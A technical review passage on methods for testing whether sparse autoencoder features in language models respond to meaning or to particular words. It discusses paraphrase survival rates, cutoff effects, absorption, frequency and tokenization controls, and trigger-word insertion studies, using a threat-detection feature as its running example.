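Lu and colleagues measure the frequency of a whole paraphrase as the geometric mean of its words' frequencies, which amounts to averaging their Zipf values. This is convenient but ignores which words go together. White and Arase checked word combinations against a large collection of American English. In their very rare sentences, 86% of the closely linked word pairs, such as a verb and its object, never occurred in the collection, compared with 18% in the common sentences. Even within one band and pattern, accuracy was 78.0% for the quarter of sentences with the most familiar combinations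 and 75.8% for the quarter with the least familiar, so a small effect remains after matching single words.

Another approach is to balance the differences in frequency. If half of the rewrites replace a common word with a rare one and half do the reverse, the average change in frequency is about zero. Suppose a feature's activity falls by 0.60 when the new word is rarer and by 0.10 when it is more common. The average change, −0.35, is the effect of rewording, and frequency adds or subtracts 0.25. This assumes that frequency has an effect of the same size in both directions. The method also requires separate originals that contain rare words, because reversing the existing swaps would only flip the sign of each difference. Changing "slaughter" to "kill" compares the same two texts as changing "kill" to "slaughter".

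The four cells of the basic design provide a further control. If "slaughter" replaces "kill" in both a threat and a harmless message about a football match, the two swaps involve the same change in tokens and frequency. Any effect this change has equally on both messages cancels out of the interaction. This may not help with a good threat feature, because its activity in the football message is already near zero and can hardly fall further.

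### Splitting the same string in different ways

The same text can be split into different tokens without changing its meaning or word frequencies. A tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, but its vocabulary usually allows many other splits. For example, the word "kill" could enter the model as one token, as "k" and "ill", or as four letters. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) describes how to sample these alternatives at random from all possible ones and compare the model's outputs. Robustness to them varies by language, so a study in Serbian can't rely on a check done in English.

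Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tried this on three instruction-tuned models with 20 benchmarks. They split each text at random into smaller tokens than usual, or into single characters:

| Model | Performance kept, random splits | Performance kept, single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

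The models did well given that they had never seen text in this form, though their performance fell further as the text was split into smaller pieces. The strongest of the three models kept the most of its performance, so the problem may be less serious in current models, which are far more capable.

In a study of features, one can split "kill" into two tokens and check whether the threat feature is still active at the end of the word. If it is, splitting alone probably doesn't deactivate the feature. A negative result is harder to interpret, because models seem to process oddly split words as misspellings. The instruction-tuned Llama model repeated 92% of oddly split words correctly. But when it was given a misspelled word and an oddly split but correctly spelled one, it identified the misspelled word only 55.8% of the time, barely above chance.

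A forced split therefore differs from a natural one. The training data contained "slaughter" in its usual pieces but never "kill" as "k" and "ill". The forced split makes the word unfamiliar, as a typo would, so it probably exaggerates the damage that ordinary splitting does. The test is therefore hard to pass, but it gives a poor estimate of the size of the ordinary effect.

### Adjusting by regression

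Often too few pairs survive matching, and the alternative is to keep them all and estimate what tokens and frequency contribute. For each pair, one records the change in the feature's activity, the number of extra tokens in the rewrite and the change in Zipf frequency, and then fits:

change = β₀ + β₁ · (extra tokens) + β₂ · (change in Zipf frequency) + error

The intercept β₀ is the expected change for a rewrite with equal tokens and equal frequency. In an invented study, the average change is −0.60. The rewrites have one extra token on average, and each extra token goes with a change of −0.20. They are also ten times rarer on average, a change of −1 on the Zipf scale, and each tenfold rise in frequency goes with a change of +0.15. A fitted regression line passes through the averages, so:

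β₀ = −0.60 − (−0.20 × 1) − (0.15 × −1) = −0.25

Token count accounts for 0.20 of the fall and word frequency for 0.15, which leaves 0.25 for everything else about the new wording. The earlier example of an equivalence test used a margin of 0.5. The raw change is too large to count as "the same" under that margin, but the adjusted change might be small enough, depending on its confidence interval.

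Both numbers are worth reporting because they measure different things. For a moderator who wants to know how much activity the feature loses when people reword threats as these rewrites do, the relevant number is 0.60, because real rewordings also contain rare and split words. The 0.25 is relevant to whether the feature is tied to the original words themselves.

A regression can't separate the effects of token count and word frequency if the two always change together. If every extra token came with exactly a tenfold drop in frequency, slopes of −0.20 and 0.15 would fit the data as well as slopes of −0.35 and 0. The intercept would be the same, but the division between tokens and frequency would be meaningless. The intercept is less reliable when no rewrite is close to its original in tokens and frequency, because it then describes a kind of pair that isn't in the data. Including some rewrites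 that are shorter or more common than their originals solves both problems. The formula also assumes linear effects, but a feature that is already at zero can't fall any further.

The same method works for a verdict, with the change in log-odds as the dependent variable. Zhou and colleagues used a version of it to compare how much of the judge's preference was explained by perplexity alone and by perplexity and language together. This comparison is worth making routinely. If adding token count and word frequency barely improves the fit, they probably had little effect on the verdict, provided that they varied enough for an effect to show.

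### A check with too little range

That last condition is a problem for a check in Karne's smaller Serbian study, which compared the same sentences in Latin and Cyrillic letters. The two scripts share no tokens, so Karne asked whether differences in token count could explain differences in feature overlap. Across sentence pairs, the correlation between the difference in token count and the Jaccard overlap was 0.055 (p = 0.188). Karne concludes that this rules out tokenization as an explanation.

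The numbers don't support such a firm conclusion. The scripts differed by only one or two tokens on average, and a correlation is bound to be weak when one variable hardly varies. For example, if each extra token lowered the overlap by 0.01, and other causes made the overlap vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, token differences with a standard deviation of 1 would give a correlation of about −0.10. The same effect would give −0.45 if the token differences had a standard deviation of 5.

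The study also had only 30 sets of sentences, but a correlation of 0.055 with a p-value of 0.188 implies about 570 data points. Karne presumably counted the same pairs again for each model and layer. Repeating pairs adds hardly any new information about token counts, and it mixes in variation from other sources, since the average overlap for identical sentences rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest. With 30 independent pairs, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.055 would run from about −0.31 to 0.41.

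Even a precise result would cover only the number of tokens, and two sentences with 12 tokens each can be split at different places. The check also compared scripts, not paraphrases, so it can't show whether extra tokens reduced the overlap between an original and its rewording.

Karne's main finding holds up fairly well against this criticism. Different tokens should make the active features less alike, so they can't easily explain why the same sentence had an overlap of 0.58 across scripts when unrelated sentences had 0.28. It is still unclear how much higher the overlap would have been with identical tokens. One could get an idea by forcing two, five, and then ten extra splits into the Latin sentences and measuring each version's overlap with the normal one. This would vary the token count widely without changing any letters.

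## Measuring whether a feature survives rewording

If rewrites keep the meaning of the originals and roughly match them in token count and word frequency, researchers can count how often a feature stays active on the rewrites. The count depends on both what the feature responds to and the SAE's rule for switching features on and off.

### The survival rate and its baseline

The survival rate is the share of cases in which a feature active on a text stays active on its rewrite. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, call it feature sensitivity. For feature *i*, their definition amounts to:

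Sᵢ = average of P(Aᵢ(x′) = 1) over all texts x with Aᵢ(x) = 1

Here Aᵢ(x) is 1 if the feature is active on text x and 0 if it isn't, and x′ is a random paraphrase of x. To estimate the survival rate Sᵢ, one collects texts on which the feature is active, writes several paraphrases of each, finds the share of each text's paraphrases that still activate the feature, and averages these shares. If a threat feature stays active on all three paraphrases of one threat, two of three for another, and one of three for a third, its survival rate is (1 + 0.67 + 0.33) / 3 = 0.67. Averaging within each text first keeps texts with many paraphrases from counting more.

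A feature that is active on every text has a survival rate of 1, so a survival rate means little without a baseline. For their baseline, Huang and colleagues used mismatched paraphrases, which are paraphrases of a different text. In GPT-2 small, the features they call rare survived in 69.0% of true paraphrases but were also active on 45.2% of mismatched ones, so only the difference of about 24 points depends on the particular text.

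The 45.2% is surprisingly high, because "rare" here means active on 0.5% to 5% of tokens. It is probably high because the researchers measured frequency on single tokens, but for the paraphrase test they averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a text and ran the SAE on the average. The SAE learned from single tokens, so an average of dozens is an unusual input and may activate features that few single tokens would.

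Mismatched texts are an easy baseline to beat, as are Karne's random sentences. A stricter baseline for a threat feature would use paraphrases of harmless messages about the same scene.

### New texts that resemble a feature's examples

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested features on newly generated texts rather than paraphrases. For each feature, they collected 15 short excerpts that activate it, each with ten tokens on either side of the activating token. They then had GPT-4.1-mini generate ten new texts with the traits the excerpts share. The feature's score is the fraction of these texts on which it is active. They gave GPT-4.1-mini no label for the feature, so a bad label couldn't lower the score.

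Most of the features tested in a million-feature SAE for Gemma 2 2B did well, but some with clear, accurate labels did not. Of 1,347 features with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of their new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. A consistent list of top examples doesn't show how many similar texts fail to activate the feature.

To check whether the generated texts were poor imitations, Tian and colleagues showed raters a feature's real examples alongside one more text, without revealing where that text came from. The raters called 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts. The comparison included only 24 real texts, so the two rates are effectively equal. Eight of the well-labelled features scored zero, in three cases possibly because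 the generated texts put the trigger word at the very start, with no context before it.

A high score doesn't show that a feature follows meaning, because the new texts may keep the trigger word. The paper illustrates the method with a feature for watermelons, and every sentence in the illustration, real or generated, contains the word "watermelon". GPT-4.1-mini was instructed to preserve any trait that all the examples share, which includes a shared word. A feature that detects only the token "watermelon" would therefore get a perfect score.

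This makes the method useful alongside a paraphrase test. If a feature is active on nearly every new sentence with "watermelon" but not on "the big striped fruit we eat in August", it is probably lexical. If it is also inactive on many sentences that contain the word, its failure to activate on a paraphrase isn't evidence that it follows the word.

The published averages also cover only selected features. Tian and colleagues dropped every feature that was inactive on more than 10% of its own shortened excerpts. Across 112 SAEs of various types, this raised the average score from 0.83 to 0.98, and in the widest SAEs for Gemma it removed 79% of the features. The filter is reasonable if the aim is to avoid lowering a feature's score because its excerpts were shortened. But it would also remove any feature that needs more than ten tokens of earlier context, which may include some of the most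 semantic features.

### How a cutoff drops a feature

Huang and colleagues studied TopK SAEs, and they call *k*, the number of features the SAE keeps on each input, the active budget. Suppose the budget is three, and someone rewrites "I will kill you tonight" as "Tonight is your last night". The scores are invented:

| Feature | Score on the original | Score on the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking to "you" | 6.0 | 5.8 |
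| Near future | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Threat | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Night-time | 2.2 | 2.5 |

On the original, the threat feature takes the last of the three places. Its margin, meaning its score minus that of the highest-scoring excluded feature, is 0.2. On the paraphrase, its score falls by only 0.1, but the night-time feature's score rises by 0.3 because the new sentence mentions the night twice. The margin is now −0.2, so the SAE sets the threat feature to zero. Someone who looked only at which features are active would conclude that the feature had stopped detecting the threat.

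More generally, a feature with margin *m* drops out when the paraphrase changes its margin by less than −*m*. If these changes follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then:

P(dropout) = Φ((−m − μ) / σ)

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With μ = −0.4 and σ = 1, a feature with a margin of 0.1 drops out 62% of the time, and one with a margin of 2 drops out about 5% of the time. A negative μ is plausible because a feature that barely passed the cutoff on the original probably did so partly because of some detail of the wording, which a paraphrase tends to remove.

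Huang and colleagues sorted the selected features in GPT-2 into eight equal groups by margin, the distance from the selection cutoff. After paraphrasing, 94.1% of the group nearest the cutoff dropped out, compared with 0.6% of the group farthest from it. The 94.1% figure is probably too high for active features. The groups contain 37,756 cases in total, almost exactly 295 text pairs times 128 selected features, so they seem to include features that were selected with negative scores and were already inactive on the original text. In a second check, on a public JumpReLU SAE for Gemma 2 9B, only features active on the original text were counted, and the dropout rate fell from 61.8% nearest the threshold to 1.5% farthest from it. Margins predicted dropout under both selection rules, which matters more than the exact rates.

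### Active budget and dictionary width

Larger SAEs usually have both more features and a larger active budget. To separate the two, Huang and colleagues trained SAEs with every combination of three widths and three budgets, three times each. The table gives the average survival rate of rare features at each level:

| What varied | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active budget (32, 64, 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
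| Number of features (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Width hardly mattered, while quadrupling the budget lowered the score by about 15 points. Over the same range, the widest SAE's reconstruction error fell from 1.35 to 0.89. A researcher who chose the SAE with the lowest reconstruction error would have picked the one with the least stable rare features.

A larger budget probably lowers the average survival rate mainly because it counts weaker activations as active, and these are the easiest to lose. On any text, a few features score high and a great many score low, so the scores are closer together further down the ranking. As the budget grew, the share of texts on which the last selected feature scored less than 0.01 above the first excluded one rose from 10% to 27% to 54%. This doesn't mean that a larger budget makes a strongly active feature less stable. In a given SAE,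 a larger budget lowers the cutoff, which leaves every feature that was already active further above it.

That would also help explain why Tian and colleagues found almost the opposite. In their JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, the average score was between 0.92 and 0.94 with 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million. At any width, SAEs with more active features scored slightly higher. The trends were similar, though noisier, in other types of SAE, including TopK. But two thirds of their starting excerpts were those where a feature was most active, and a strongly active feature stays above a lower cutoff more easily. Huang and colleagues started from any active feature, however weak.

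The two studies also looked at mostly different features. Huang and colleagues left out any feature that was active on less than 0.5% of tokens, which excluded about three quarters of the features that were ever active in their main SAE. Tian and colleagues required only 15 activating excerpts in two million tokens, so most of their features were probably rarer than the "rare" ones in GPT-2. Their SAE widths also went up to a million, whereas the GPT-2 experiment stopped at 12,288. Both findings may well be right for the features they cover.

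A survival test should therefore sample starting texts across the feature's range of activity and report survival separately for weak and strong activations. A feature that survives 95% of the time when it starts strong and 20% when it starts weak behaves differently from one that survives 60% of the time at every starting strength, even if their averages are the same.

### A repair that helps less than it seems

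Huang and colleagues then tried to fix the problem in training. They added a penalty that applies when a feature is active on a text but does not rank above the competing features near the cutoff on the text's paraphrase. On 1,712 new text pairs, this raised the survival rate of rare features from 46.7% to 55.5%, with almost no loss in reconstruction. Another penalty, meant to widen the gap at the cutoff on every text, quadrupled the reconstruction error and made survival worse.

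The gain is less impressive when compared with the mismatched baseline. In the check that used this baseline, the repair raised survival in true paraphrases from 69.0% to 75.5%, but it also raised activity on mismatched ones from 45.2% to 50.7%, so the gap grew by only one point. The repaired SAE mostly keeps its features active more often, even on texts with a different meaning. The repair also worked less well on other models. Survival rose by 1.7 points for a small Qwen model, where it was already 93%, and fell by 0.8 points for Gemma 2 9B.

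Absolute survival rates also vary a lot between sets of texts. The same unrepaired SAEs had a survival rate of 58.5% on the smaller set of pairs used for choosing the method and 46.7% on the larger one, so a comparison between two features or two SAEs is only fair if both are measured on the same texts.

### When a more specific feature takes over

Besides missing the cutoff, a semantic feature can fail to activate because of absorption. Suppose an SAE has one feature for threats and another for veiled threats. Both should be active on "You won't live to see tomorrow". But if the direction of the veiled-threat feature already includes the general threat direction, the SAE can reconstruct the activation with one feature instead of two. Training favors using fewer features, so the general feature ends up staying off whenever the veiled-threat feature is on, and represents only threats that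 aren't veiled.

Absorption can easily make a general threat feature look lexical in a paraphrase test. Rewording a blunt threat often makes it a veiled one, and the general feature can then turn off because a more specific threat feature has replaced it. *A is for Absorption* (2024) also describes partial absorption, in which the general feature stays active but only weakly. This leaves the feature closer to the cutoff, where competition from other features can remove it.

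Researchers usually measure absorption with a spelling task. They train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to detect whether a word begins with "s", and find the sparse autoencoder's main features for that letter. They then look for words where the main features fail but the probe is right, as *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains. If another active feature points in nearly the same direction as the probe, they count the word as absorbed.

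The replacement can be hard to find, because it is seldom a single feature. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) found 7,067 absorbing features in 31 SAEs, and each took over only about 1% of the words that the general feature missed. None was simply a narrower version of the general feature. An "st" feature, for example, overlaps with the feature for initial "s" but is also active on other words. The paper also warns that not every miss is absorption. Of 84 Indonesian verbs with the prefix "ber-" that the probe got right and the general feature missed, only 1 was absorbed. The model itself represented the first letter of these verbs weakly.

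Merging can also favor the general feature. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, considers a text that involves several related things at once, such as an apple, a banana and a pear. Let each active feature cost λ, and let α be the size of what sets each fruit apart from a shared "fruit" direction. Using *k* specific features costs kλ. Using only the shared feature costs λ plus an error of α²k, which is cheaper when:

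λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With three fruits and α = 0.5, this happens once λ exceeds 0.375. A feature for one kind of threat might disappear in the same way when a paraphrase hints at several kinds.

### Finding out why a feature disappeared

If a feature is active on "I will kill you tonight" and inactive on "You won't live to see tomorrow", there are thus at least three explanations. It may respond to "kill", rivals may have outranked it, or a more specific feature may have absorbed it. These leave different traces:

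| Explanation | The feature's raw score on the paraphrase | Other features on the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | Drops to its level on harmless messages without the word | Features for the new words may be active |
| Outranked | Nearly unchanged, but below the cutoff | A rival's score has risen slightly |
| Absorbed | May be low or negative | More specific threat features are active |

The easiest check is to read the raw score, before the SAE applies its cutoff. If the threat feature scores 2.4 on the original, 2.3 on the paraphrase and about 0.3 on harmless messages, it still detects the threat, and only the cutoff keeps it from being active. A drop to 0.3 on the paraphrase could mean that the feature is lexical or that absorption has occurred. *A is for Absorption* shows in a toy model that the general feature can learn a negative weight on the specific concept, which lowers its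 raw score too.

Looking for related features can separate those two cases, much as in the spelling task. A threat probe trained on separate messages indicates whether the model's activations still contain the information. If the probe classifies the paraphrase as a threat, the next step is to search for active features that align with the probe's direction. It makes sense to choose the group of threat features in advance and measure how often at least one stays active after rewording. This will happen by chance more often in larger groups, so the group needs its own mismatched baseline.

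Comparing whole sets of active features is a poor substitute for this search. In *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), controlled changes to a text's meaning altered the set of active features in ways that didn't match how much people thought the concept had changed.

A second SAE for the same layer helps to show whether the problem lies in the first SAE or in the model. It can differ from the first in width, activation rule or only random seed. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) cites evidence that SAEs trained on identical data with different seeds learn substantially different features. The matching threat feature therefore has to be found again by its meaning effect on the four kinds of message, not by its number or label. If the new feature is active on the paraphrases that the old one missed, the model still had the information and the loss came from the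 first SAE.

Whether a feature reappears under other random seeds is also a weak clue to whether it tracks wording or meaning. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that features that fail to reappear tend to represent punctuation and pieces of words, while those that do reappear more often describe how words function in context. However, many features for ordinary words also reappear.

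Individual neurons offer a comparison that doesn't depend on an SAE. They are already part of the model, so there is no dictionary to train, no limit on how many can be active, and no training penalty to cause absorption. A neuron tends to mix several concepts, but *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that MLP neurons can describe a model's workings about as sparsely as SAE features do. One can rank neurons by their meaning effect on one group of threats and harmless messages, then test the highest-ranked ones on paraphrases of another group. Neuron activations are rarely exactly zero, so the comparison should use their size or a threshold chosen beforehand.

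If a few neurons separate reworded threats from harmless messages but the SAE feature doesn't activate on those threats, the feature is a bad guide to what the model represents. If neurons, a second SAE and a probe all fail on the same paraphrases, the model probably doesn't represent them as threats at that layer, in which case choosing a different feature there won't help.

### SAEs that rely less on single tokens

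Several groups have tried to build SAEs with fewer lexical features. This is hard partly because sparse training tends to favor recurring cues. A model's activation at a token also resembles the activation it would have for that token alone, which *Tokenized SAEs* found in small and mid-sized models, even in late layers. And common tokens appear so often in training that an SAE can lower its error a lot by memorising them.

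The remedy in *Tokenized SAEs* is a lookup table T with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The SAE adds the current token's vector to its reconstruction:

x̂ = D f + c + T[token]

Features no longer have to rebuild the part that depends only on the token. In the resulting SAEs for GPT-2 small, fewer features matched a single token. In a blind rating of 20 features on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning), the average complexity rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for TopK SAEs. The sample is tiny, and 10% to 50% of the features in the middle and later layers were never active. The table changes only the reconstruction. Each feature still reads the full activation, including the part that identifies the token, so it can still respond to a specific word.

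Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, used the fact that meaning usually changes more slowly than wording. They set aside a fifth of the features as high-level and trained them to have similar values on neighbouring tokens and different values on other texts. Simple classifiers identified the subject of an exam question, and which question a token came from, more accurately with features from these sparse autoencoders (SAEs) than with features from standard SAEs. They lost little or no accuracy on parts of speech. When a plain penalty on changes between neighbouring tokens replaced the contrast with other texts, accuracy fell by about 7 points for subject and 10 for question.

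This is good evidence that the high-level features carry information about topic and context, but the study didn't test whether they survive paraphrasing. A feature that does survive may still not be specific enough to support a verdict. For example, a feature for violence could stay active throughout a threat and all its paraphrases, and also throughout a news report about a threat.

*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to directly testing whether features survive rewording. Its sparse autoencoders (SAEs) take as input the average activation over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens. Mean-Chunk reconstructs that average. Cross-Chunk predicts the average of another passage from the same document, which should favor content the two passages share over the wording of either. A language model judged that 34.8% of a random sample of Mean-Chunk's features represented a high-level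 concept, compared with 17.2% for a standard BatchTopK SAE. Cross-Chunk was best at matching passages from the same document that shared at most a tenth of their words. The right passage was among its top five candidates 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the best token-level SAE.

The researchers also tested backtracking, where a text describes someone abandoning a plan and trying another. They chose one backtracking feature per SAE and fixed a detection threshold. A language model then rewrote the test passages to keep the change of plan but remove cue words such as "wait". Mean-Chunk's feature still detected 66% of the rewritten passages, while the features of both token-level SAEs detected under 5%.

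The comparison wasn't even-handed, however. The instructions for the rewrites excluded words that had triggered the token-level SAEs' features, but nobody did a matching search for words that Mean-Chunk's feature might depend on. For a second set of passages, which had the cues but no reasoning, the instructions required those same token-level trigger words. The result shows clearly that the token-level features needed their trigger words, but it is weaker evidence that the chunk-level feature needs none. On a score that combined both kinds of passage, BatchTopK reached 46.6%, and three versions of an SAE that combines the two chunk-level aims reached between 59.2% and 64.0%, a much smaller lead.

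Averaging over longer stretches is attractive for verdicts because they are usually about a whole text. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) introduces SAEs that average over an entire turn of a conversation. But an average doesn't show which word activated a feature, so researchers would have to edit the text to find out. Short messages may also be a problem, since "I will kill you tonight" has about five tokens and the chunk-level SAEs were never trained on fewer than 32.

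## Inserting trigger words and searching for counterexamples

A paraphrase test removes a suspected trigger word and keeps the meaning, while the opposite test inserts the word into a text that lacks the meaning. If a supposed threat feature activates when someone adds "kill" to a recipe, it can activate without a threat. Ma and colleagues ran both tests on a large scale with features that seemed to track reasoning.

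There were good reasons to doubt such features. *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) reported that amplifying "reasoning features" raised benchmark scores by 2.2% and made the model's written reasoning 20.5% longer. A feature for the word "wait" could have the same effect, because amplifying it would make the model write "wait" more often, which may lead it to reconsider its answer. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which inserting "wait" at the end of a model's reasoning was enough to improve its maths scores. When they amplified three features, benchmark scores stayed the same or fell.

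### From 100 candidate features to a few words

Ma and colleagues compared 1,000 reasoning texts with 1,000 ordinary texts from the Pile, a large and varied collection of English writing. The reasoning texts were step-by-step solutions, either to hard maths problems or to general questions. They cut every text to 64 tokens and scored each feature by its highest activity at any token. Then they ranked the features by Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in averages relative to the spread of the data:

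d = (mean on reasoning texts − mean on ordinary texts) / pooled standard deviation

They kept the top 100 features in each of 14 main settings (seven combinations of model and layer, with two reasoning datasets each). These features separated the two kinds of text fairly well, with an average d between 0.68 and 1.04.

For each feature, they averaged its activity over all occurrences of each token in the reasoning texts, which gave a ranking of likely trigger words. They inserted three of the top ten into ordinary texts and compared 500 texts with the inserted words to 500 without. They did this in eight ways, such as putting the words at the start, scattering them, replacing existing words, or using short phrases instead of single tokens. The largest of the eight values of d decided the feature's class:

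| Class | Largest effect of insertion | Required p-value | Share of features in the 14 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | d of at least 0.8 | Below 0.01 | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | Below 0.01 | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | Below 0.05 | 18% |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2, or not significant | None | 26% |

The share of features that fell into the first three classes varied a lot from model to model. It ranged from 45% to 90% depending on the setting (59% to 94% in the January 2026 version of the paper). In extra tests on two older Gemma 2 models, the share was as low as 43%, and at most 8% of features showed a large effect.

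The 45% to 90% range includes some very weak responses. If activity followed a normal distribution, a random text with the inserted words would produce higher activity than one without them 56% of the time at d = 0.2, and 71% of the time at d = 0.8. A "weakly token-driven" feature may therefore barely react to its own top words. The range drops to 23% to 66% if only large effects are counted.

In 8 of the 14 settings, inserting three words into a text of 64 tokens produced a larger average d than comparing reasoning texts with ordinary ones. The comparison is rough because the two values of d use different standard deviations, but it shows that a high d is weak evidence of what a feature responds to.

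Averages can also make the inserted words look more powerful than they are for a typical feature. For layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B on maths problems, Ma and colleagues report that insertion brought activity up to the level of real reasoning text:

| Text | Mean activity | Median activity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 416.5 | 26.2 |
| Ordinary with inserted words | 549.8 | 68.5 |
| Reasoning | 558.3 | 144.2 |

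The mean closes 94% of the gap between ordinary and reasoning text, but the median closes only 36%. A few features with huge values probably account for most of the mean. Fewer features responded in this setting than in any other, so the match in means is a poor indicator of how the features behaved.

### Counterexamples written by a model

Across the 14 settings, 364 features counted as context-dependent. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 from each setting, 248 in all, and had Gemini 3 Pro look for texts that would contradict the link between each feature and reasoning.

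Gemini received the feature's top tokens and some reasoning texts that activated it, with the activity at each token. It proposed a pattern that the feature might be detecting. It then wrote five texts that contained the pattern but no reasoning, and five paraphrases of the feature's most activating reasoning texts that avoided the pattern. The thresholds for a valid counterexample were:

τ = 0.5 × the feature's highest activity on the original reasoning texts

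false positive: a non-reasoning text with activity above τ

false negative: a paraphrased reasoning text with activity below 0.1τ

If a feature's highest activity is 10, a non-reasoning text counts as a counterexample only if it raises the activity above 5, and a paraphrase counts only if the activity stays below 0.5. The search stopped once it had three valid counterexamples of each kind, or after ten rounds. Gemini then classified the feature using all the evidence.

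None of the 248 features passed. Gemini classified all of them as confounds, 236 with high confidence. One feature in Gemma-3-4B was strongly active on a solution that began "First, I need to identify the core mathematical operation". It was just as active on "First, I need to wipe the table", but barely active on a paraphrase that just divided the 9 cookies by 3 people. It almost certainly responds to the phrase "First, I need to".

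Some of the published examples are less clear-cut. Ma and colleagues count deliberate planning as a form of reasoning, yet some of the "non-reasoning" texts are plans. In one, the writer works out how to pack china, wrapping the plates separately and cushioning the cups. Some paraphrases also lost the reasoning in the original. One original, in which the writer considers which areas of AI to discuss, seems to have become a plain statement about current trends in AI, so a feature that tracked deliberation should stop activating on the paraphrase.

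Two more features, supposedly for technical words and for words from school maths problems, may have been responding to formatting. Gemini put asterisks around the trigger words in the false positives for these features, as if to make them bold, and some of the reasoning texts that activated the features also contained asterisks.

Ma and colleagues report no human check of the counterexamples. The thresholds guarantee that the feature's activity was high or low, but Gemini judged whether a text contained reasoning. People could settle this by rating the texts without knowing the feature's activity, as they would for ordinary paraphrases.

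### Why sparsity might favor a recurring word

The theory that Ma and colleagues offer, in which an SAE keeps a recurring cue and drops whatever varies, would explain these results. In their main theorem, the cue has size *a*, and the varied part has total size *b* spread over k − 1 other directions. With a sparsity penalty of strength λ, and so a cutoff of λ/2, the expected energy that remains from the varied part is at most:

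b²Ψ(u), where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b) and Ψ(u) = 2φ(u)/u

Here φ is the standard normal density. Each varied coordinate has a standard deviation of b/√(k − 1), so *u* is the cutoff measured in standard deviations. Spreading the same variation over more directions makes each coordinate smaller, so *u* rises and more coordinates fall below the cutoff.

The proof includes an exact formula for the surviving share as an intermediate step, 2[(1 + u²)(1 − Φ(u)) − uφ(u)], where Φ is the cumulative distribution. With λ/b = 0.5, the two formulas give:

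| Varied directions (k − 1) | u | Bound, Ψ(u) | Exact share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.0 | 0.484 | 0.151 |
| 64 | 2.0 | 0.054 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.014 | 0.002 |

If *a* equals *b*, the cue keeps three quarters of its size in every row. The variation is nearly gone by 64 directions, and the exact loss is greater than the bound implies.

For TopK SAEs, which keep the *K* largest coordinates, the paper's bound on the surviving share is much weaker, at K/(k − 1) × (2 ln(2(k − 1)) + 2). The SAEs that Wang and colleagues trained have K = 128 and operate on activations with 4,096 numbers. Even if the variation filled all 4,095 directions other than the cue, the bound would allow 63% of it to survive, though a direct calculation gives about 20%. Neither version of the theorem covers the Gemma SAEs in the main experiments, which use JumpReLU, although JumpReLU also discards small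 values.

The bigger problem is that the theorem assumes the examples share only the cue. If the model instead has a single direction for "this is a threat", present whether the text says "kill" or "you won't live to see the morning", then that direction is also stable and easy to represent, and by the same mathematics the SAE should keep it. According to this theory, SAEs tend to keep whatever recurs, so they learn lexical features only where the model has no shared direction for the meaning. Whether it has one for reasoning or for threats is an empirical question.

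### How much the failures prove

The experiment provides strong evidence against the common practice of calling a feature a reasoning feature solely because it has a high d between reasoning and ordinary text. Such labels will probably be wrong. Whether SAEs contain any semantic features for reasoning is a harder question, and the evidence on it is weaker.

One reason is how Ma and colleagues chose the candidates. Cutting a solution to 64 tokens often leaves little more than its opening, where phrases like "First, I need to" are most common. The ordinary texts differ from the solutions in genre as well as in reasoning. Someone who looked for a threat feature by comparing threatening messages with encyclopedia articles would similarly find many features for "you", "I will" and informal spelling.

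The two reasoning datasets support this. For the same Gemma model and layer, the top 100 features from maths problems and the top 100 from general questions shared only 11 to 32 features. A general reasoning feature should appear on both lists, so most candidates were probably specific to the style or subject of one dataset.

Taking the best of eight insertion methods probably inflates the effect size d only slightly. With 500 texts on each side, the standard error of d is about 0.06. If all eight methods had the same true effect, picking the largest would inflate it by about 0.09 at most. That could move some features from just below 0.2 to just above it, but it couldn't raise an effect of zero to 0.8. The choice does limit the claim, because the result only shows that at least one way of inserting the words raises activity. In the one setting where the paper gives a breakdown, putting the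 words at the very start of the text worked best for 70% of the features, though such a jumble of words would rarely appear there naturally.

Scoring a text by its most active token also helps insertion succeed, because a single trigger word can set the score for the whole text. The same feature can therefore look more or less lexical depending on the scoring method. Wang and colleagues examined a related issue in their test of backtracking by rescoring the token-level features over chunks of 128 tokens and resetting the detection thresholds. The BatchTopK feature's rejection rate for texts with cue words but no backtracking rose by 24 percentage points, but its detection rate for genuine examples fell by 31 points.

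The inserted words may carry meaning, too. If someone puts "kill", "you" and "tonight" at the start of a recipe, the text contains a hint of a threat, and the phrase "kill you" is a stronger one. "Therefore" and "subtract" also suggest reasoning. A semantic feature might reasonably activate slightly in response. Insertion measures how much the word adds when there is no threat. It can't show whether the feature would also activate on a threat without the word, and some features may respond to both the word and the threat.

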